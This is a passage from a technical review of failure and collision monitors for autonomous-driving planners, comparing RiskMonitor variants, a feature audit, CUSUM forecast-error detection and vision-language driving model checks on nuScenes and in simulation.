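The monitors trained on the same 700 scenes as the planners, although a model's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data. The problem seems minor here, because a collision weight of 0.75 implies that about one in 13 training plans had a collision, which is close to the rate on new scenes. But the planner's internal features differed noticeably between training scenes and new ones, and the team warns that this may make a monitor do worse on unseen drives.

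### With and without geometry

The planners internally represent the planned path and each road user as a token, which is a list of 256 or 512 numbers. The simpler version of the monitor, RiskMonitor-T, receives only these tokens. It compares the path's token with every road user's token, gives more weight to the road users that seem relevant, and turns the weighted combination into a risk score.

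RiskMonitor-G also receives geometry. For each road user it gets 119 numbers, most of them distances between the planned path and the user's forecast positions at the six future moments. The planner forecasts six possible paths for each user, and the monitor receives all six with their probabilities. It then calculates

risk = σ(u + maxₐ rₐ)

where u is the score from the weighted combination, rₐ is a separate score for road user a, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula takes the highest individual score because a single colliding road user is enough to cause a collision.

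The team tested both versions on UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, using 150 new scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The table shows the results for UniAD. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all alarm thresholds. Random guessing would give an average precision of about 0.08.

| Monitor | AUROC (95% interval) | Average precision | Precision when half the collisions are caught |
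|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.640 (0.589–0.687) | 0.116 | 13% |
| Overlap rule | 0.786 (0.726–0.842) | 0.366 | 58% |
| Plain loss predictor | 0.810 (0.762–0.852) | 0.313 | 28% |
| Ensemble of five planners | 0.815 (0.751–0.869) | 0.427 | 59% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.824 (0.777–0.864) | 0.360 | 34% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.903 (0.859–0.940) | 0.618 | 63% |

The overlap rule, which is not learned, applies the label's definition to the planner's own forecasts, because the true future is unknown while driving. The plain loss predictor is a small network that receives only the path's token. The ensemble score is the share of five separately trained planners whose plans the overlap rule flags.

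On one of the four planners, geometry made the clearest difference. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC was 7.9 percentage points higher than RiskMonitor-T's (interval 3.6 to 12.4), while RiskMonitor-T's was only 1.4 points higher than the plain loss predictor's, with an interval that includes zero. On the other three planners, RiskMonitor-T beat the plain loss predictor by six to eight points, and the intervals excluded zero. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC was between 0.903 and 0.908 on all four planners.

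RiskMonitor-G is much more precise than RiskMonitor-T. To catch half of the 376 collision frames in the UniAD test, RiskMonitor-G would also flag about 110 harmless frames, compared with about 370 for RiskMonitor-T.

The overlap rule is nearly as precise as RiskMonitor-G when both catch half the collisions. When both catch only 30 per cent, its precision is far lower, at 57 per cent against 93 per cent for RiskMonitor-G. The rule also gives a score of zero to every plan that does not touch a forecast road user, so it cannot rank those plans. Across the four planners, the plans it flagged covered only 45 to 61 per cent of the collisions.

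Ordinary uncertainty scores did badly. The spread of the five planners' endpoints had an AUROC of only 0.599, although the spread of an ensemble's steering angles was the best predictor of crashes in the steering simulations. Five planners may all output a path that hits a car, or output different but safe speeds on an empty road.

### Road users the planner missed

Between 10.6 and 20.7 per cent of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. RiskMonitor-T had no token or forecast for these objects, but it still ranked the collisions above harmless plans with an AUROC between 0.818 and 0.893. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the tokens contain traces of objects that the detector missed. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the monitor recognises crowded or narrow streets, where close passes are common.

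At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, RiskMonitor-G caught 79 per cent of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 17.5 per cent of those with undetected ones. On VAD and SparseDrive, it caught similar shares of both kinds. UniAD probably differs because it passes only tracked objects to its later stages.

### One false alarm every two minutes

The team also counted alarms as events, joining consecutive flagged frames into one alarm. An alarm was false if no collision frame occurred during it or in the next three seconds. RiskMonitor-G caught 34 to 54 per cent of collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent at one every 30 seconds.

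Thirty false alarms an hour would be unacceptable if each one braked the car. The test drives totaled only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour. Xiong and colleagues say they haven't shown that the monitor is ready for use. The label also makes the task artificial. The four planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so most episodes must have been close passes or plans that a car could have corrected in time.

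### Braking when the alarm sounds

To test whether the alarms prevent collisions, the team connected the monitors to UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and adds a road user that puts the car in danger. When the risk score passed the alarm threshold, the car braked to a stop and stayed there. The team chose the thresholds that maximized Youden's J on other scenes, and tested each monitor in 1,000 runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

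| Scenario | UniAD alone | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Frontal approach | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approach from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

RiskMonitor-G reduced collisions by almost two-thirds, but the overlap rule achieved about three-quarters of that reduction without training. Nearly all of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over the rule came from the frontal scenarios, which used only five recorded scenes.

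The experiment had no control for indiscriminate braking, such as a car that braked at the start of every run or at random moments. Every scenario was dangerous, so the experiment did not penalise unnecessary braking. A car that braked at once might well have stopped short of the stationary obstacle in most runs, in which case a collision rate of 0.6 per cent would be weak evidence that the monitor detects when braking is needed.

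The nearest thing to a control is NeuroNCAP's own safety rule, which brakes when UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead of the car. In earlier tests by the simulator's developers, cars with this rule crashed in every frontal and side run. Braking late is evidently not enough to prevent these crashes, but the tests don't show how well a car would do if it braked early regardless of the scene.

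RiskMonitor-T's results also suggest that performance depended partly on how readily a monitor triggered braking. It did better than RiskMonitor-G in frontal scenarios, although it was worse at ranking plans. It also flagged more harmless plans on the scenes used to set the thresholds, an average of 19 per cent against 13 per cent for RiskMonitor-G. The team presents the braking as a proof of concept and notes that the simulator cannot measure its effect on ordinary driving.

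### An audit of internal features

RiskMonitor concludes that a planner's tokens and its explicit forecasts complement each other. Advani and colleagues tested more directly whether internal features help. They added VAD's internal planning features to a monitor with simple inputs (the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path), but this did not help it predict whether the mean distance would exceed two metres. They repeated the comparison with other definitions of failure.

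They also tested whether novelty detection could predict failures, defined as a mean distance above two metres from the human's path or a collision that the human avoided. A density model of the image features had an AUROC of 0.500, exactly chance. The same kind of model applied to VAD's bird's-eye view, its internal map of the surroundings, reached 0.526. A small network trained on recorded failures, using the planning features, reached 0.844. VAD's failures in this test evidently had little to do with unfamiliar images. But the training and test scenes came from the same collection, so few of the test scenes may have been unfamiliar.

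The table compares the trained monitors under six definitions of failure. It omits the score for both sets of inputs where the paper does not give it.

| Failure | Planning features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Mean distance above 2 m, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
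| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the planning features to the simple inputs never produced an improvement that the team could distinguish from chance, even when the monitor was used to reject plans. Under the definition of failure that includes collisions, 31.4 per cent of all VAD's plans failed. After the monitor rejected the fifth it rated riskiest, the failure rate among the remaining plans was 20.0 per cent with the planning features, 17.1 per cent with the simple inputs and 17.6 per cent with both.

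The first four definitions might favour the simple monitor, because they measure how far the planned path is from the human's, and the monitor receives the planned path. For example, if the car is moving at 5 metres per second and the plan covers 40 metres in three seconds, the plan is probably wrong. The team therefore added the last two definitions, which depend on the positions of road users and road edges. The simple monitor did not receive these positions, but it matched the planning features on one of the two definitions and did better on the other.

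One reason may be that VAD computes its path from the planning features, so the path already contains much of their information about the coming manoeuvre. The dataset may also favour simple inputs. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a planner given only the car's own motion performed competitively on nuScenes. Their other test, on the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, used no motion data and had the same outcome. Internal features predicted bad maps with an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.825 for the maps themselves and 0.811 for both together.

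### Telling turns from straight roads

A monitor that detects only the type of manoeuvre can get a high AUROC. Suppose that 900 frames show straight driving, with 9 failures, and 100 show turns, with 40 failures. The monitor gives every turn frame a score of 1 and every straight frame a score of 0, so its scores don't distinguish the turn frames with failures from those without.

There are 49 failures and 951 harmless frames, which make 46,599 pairs. In 35,640 of these the failure is in a turn and the harmless frame is on a straight road, so the monitor ranks them correctly. In another 10,419 pairs both frames have the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is

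(35,640 + 10,419 / 2) / 46,599 = 0.88

Within the turns alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The same is true within the straight frames.

The audit's monitors showed a similar pattern for heading errors, scoring well overall but near chance within strongly curved paths. An alarm that sounds at every turn would be useless to a driver, who can already see the turn. Xiong and colleagues did not report separate results for turns and straight roads, or for busy and quiet streets. RiskMonitor-G's score of 0.903 may therefore partly reflect its ability to recognise places where cars pass close together.

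### Where the two papers disagree

The two teams studied a similar failure in the same planner but obtained very different scores. At identifying VAD plans that passed within a metre of a road user, RiskMonitor-T reached an AUROC of 0.851 using tokens alone. Advani and colleagues' monitor reached 0.697 using the tokens of 32 road users and the planning features. The two teams also labelled failures differently. Advani's team used boxes rotated to match each vehicle and counted 12.8 per cent of plans as failures, while Xiong's team counted 7.7 per cent. RiskMonitor also received the tokens of 100 road users and averaged four networks. Nobody has tested which of these differences explain the gap in scores.

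The papers' findings are more consistent on the value of the planner's outputs. RiskMonitor-G's improvement came from forecasts for other road users, which are outputs rather than hidden features. Advani's simple monitor did not receive those forecasts, which may be why it did poorly on close passes.

Neither study tests RiskMonitor-G with the geometry but without the tokens, which would settle the question for collisions. The overlap rule uses only outputs, but it is fixed and cannot learn from past mistakes. Every learned version in RiskMonitor's ablation tests kept the tokens. A trained monitor that received only the planned path, the forecasts and the car's motion might do as well as RiskMonitor-G.

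A carmaker can use a monitor based on outputs even if the planner's supplier keeps the internal features secret. For robots, however, Park and colleagues assume that internal features contain signs of failure that neither the camera images nor the robot's actions reveal. Based on the audit, one could test this assumption by adding the features to a strong monitor built without them.

### Checking a forecast after the event

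A planner can measure the errors in its forecasts for other road users without an error predictor, by comparing each forecast with where the road user later goes. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) uses a stream of these errors to detect unfamiliar traffic.

Their method builds on CUSUM, a standard test for detecting a change in a series of measurements. It keeps a running total:

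Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)))

Here eₜ is the latest forecast error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic, and g is the distribution expected after a change. The total rises when an error is more likely under g than under f. It cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good forecasts does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, and average one metre in familiar traffic and two metres after a change. The log-likelihood ratio for an error eₜ is then eₜ − 1.5. A single five-metre error adds 3.5 to the running total, which is not enough to reach an alarm threshold of 4, and each later one-metre error reduces the total by 0.5. Repeated two-metre errors each add 0.5 and trigger the alarm after eight steps.

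Guo and Su found that errors on familiar roads fall into two groups, low and high. One forecasting model had high errors 5.9 per cent of the time on a motorway dataset, while another had them 42.3 per cent of the time in city traffic. Guo and Su therefore keep a separate total and alarm threshold for each group. At every step, their method estimates which group the latest error belongs to and updates that group's total.

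Compared with a single total, this raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 for one forecasting model and from 0.89 to 0.95 for the other. Average precision remained low, at 0.11 and 0.20, because unfamiliar moments were rare in the test. In simulated traffic that switched between easy and hard stretches, the average worst-case delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2.

The false alarm results are harder to interpret. In one experiment, the rate was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm every 29 steps. In the simulated traffic, false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart.

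The team also created the unfamiliar data artificially, altering recorded vehicle movements to make the forecasts fail while keeping the movements physically possible. Real unfamiliar traffic may not increase the errors as reliably. The method also infers the group from the error it is testing, so it could classify an unfamiliar scene that raises the error moderately as ordinary difficult traffic.

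The check comes late by design because it needs several forecast errors, and the full error of a three-second forecast is available only after three seconds. By then the car may already have acted on the bad forecasts. An error predictor gives its estimate before the car moves, but nothing later confirms or corrects it.

Neither a steering angle nor the planner's own path can be checked this way. The car tries to follow the path, so comparing its later position with the plan mainly tests how well the brakes and steering carried it out, and the error would be zero if the car followed a bad plan perfectly.

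### Driving models that explain themselves

Some recent planners are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and output both a path and a written explanation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, studied Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA model with ten billion parameters. They point out that such models, used without further training, give no calibrated measure of their uncertainty. Estimating it with dropout or ensembles requires access to the weights or new training, which may not be possible for a carmaker using another company's model.

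A change in the model's explanation might serve as a warning sign. In *Lost in Fog* (2026), the same two researchers added noise, fog or changes of brightness to 1,996 recorded clips and compared the model's outputs with those for the clean images. The explanation changed in 34 per cent of the tests. In those tests, the planned path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts at 64 points along the path, so they do not mean that the car would end up 22 metres off course.

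How much the explanation changed had almost no relation to how far the path shifted. The correlation between the similarity of the two texts and the shift was −0.027, and the path shifted no more when the explanation was completely rewritten than when it was partly edited. In 71 per cent of cases, the new explanation still described the same kind of action. A changed explanation indicates that the model's output is unstable, but not how much its driving has changed.

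This signal cannot yet serve as a monitor because it depends on comparing a disturbed image with a clean copy of the same moment, and a car in fog has only the foggy image. The car could add a little noise to its own images and check whether the explanation changes, but that would mean running a very large model at least twice. The shift between the two paths is also not a true error, because the second path could be closer to what a human would have done.

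Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that frequent failures and severe failures occur in different situations. The model tolerated more image noise at stop signals than in lane keeping. But when its explanation changed, 11.8 per cent of cases at stop signals fell into the two groups with the largest path shifts, compared with 2.9 per cent in lane keeping. A switch between stopping and going moves the path much further than a small steering correction does. An alarm threshold based only on how often the model fails would not account for this difference in severity.

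*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a check that needs no clean image. It compares the explanation from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, with the path from the same run, using a benchmark of 150 pairs. If the model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian but plans to keep its speed, something is wrong. A model that fails to detect the pedestrian could still pass the check, because the explanation "keep going, the road is clear" would match its planned path.

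A vision-language model can also monitor a different planner. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. The method uses conformal calibration to limit the chance of missing an unsafe path. The monitor may output "safe", "unsafe" or both, so it could meet the limit by outputting both in uncertain cases. The guarantee assumes the new scene comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. Snow would break this assumption, as it would for an error predictor.

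A model's stated confidence cannot replace this calibration. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested general and specialised models on clean and corrupted images and found that better accuracy did not always bring more reliable confidence. Developers could still train an error predictor based on outputs for such a model, since training needs only recorded images, the model's paths and the paths human drivers took.
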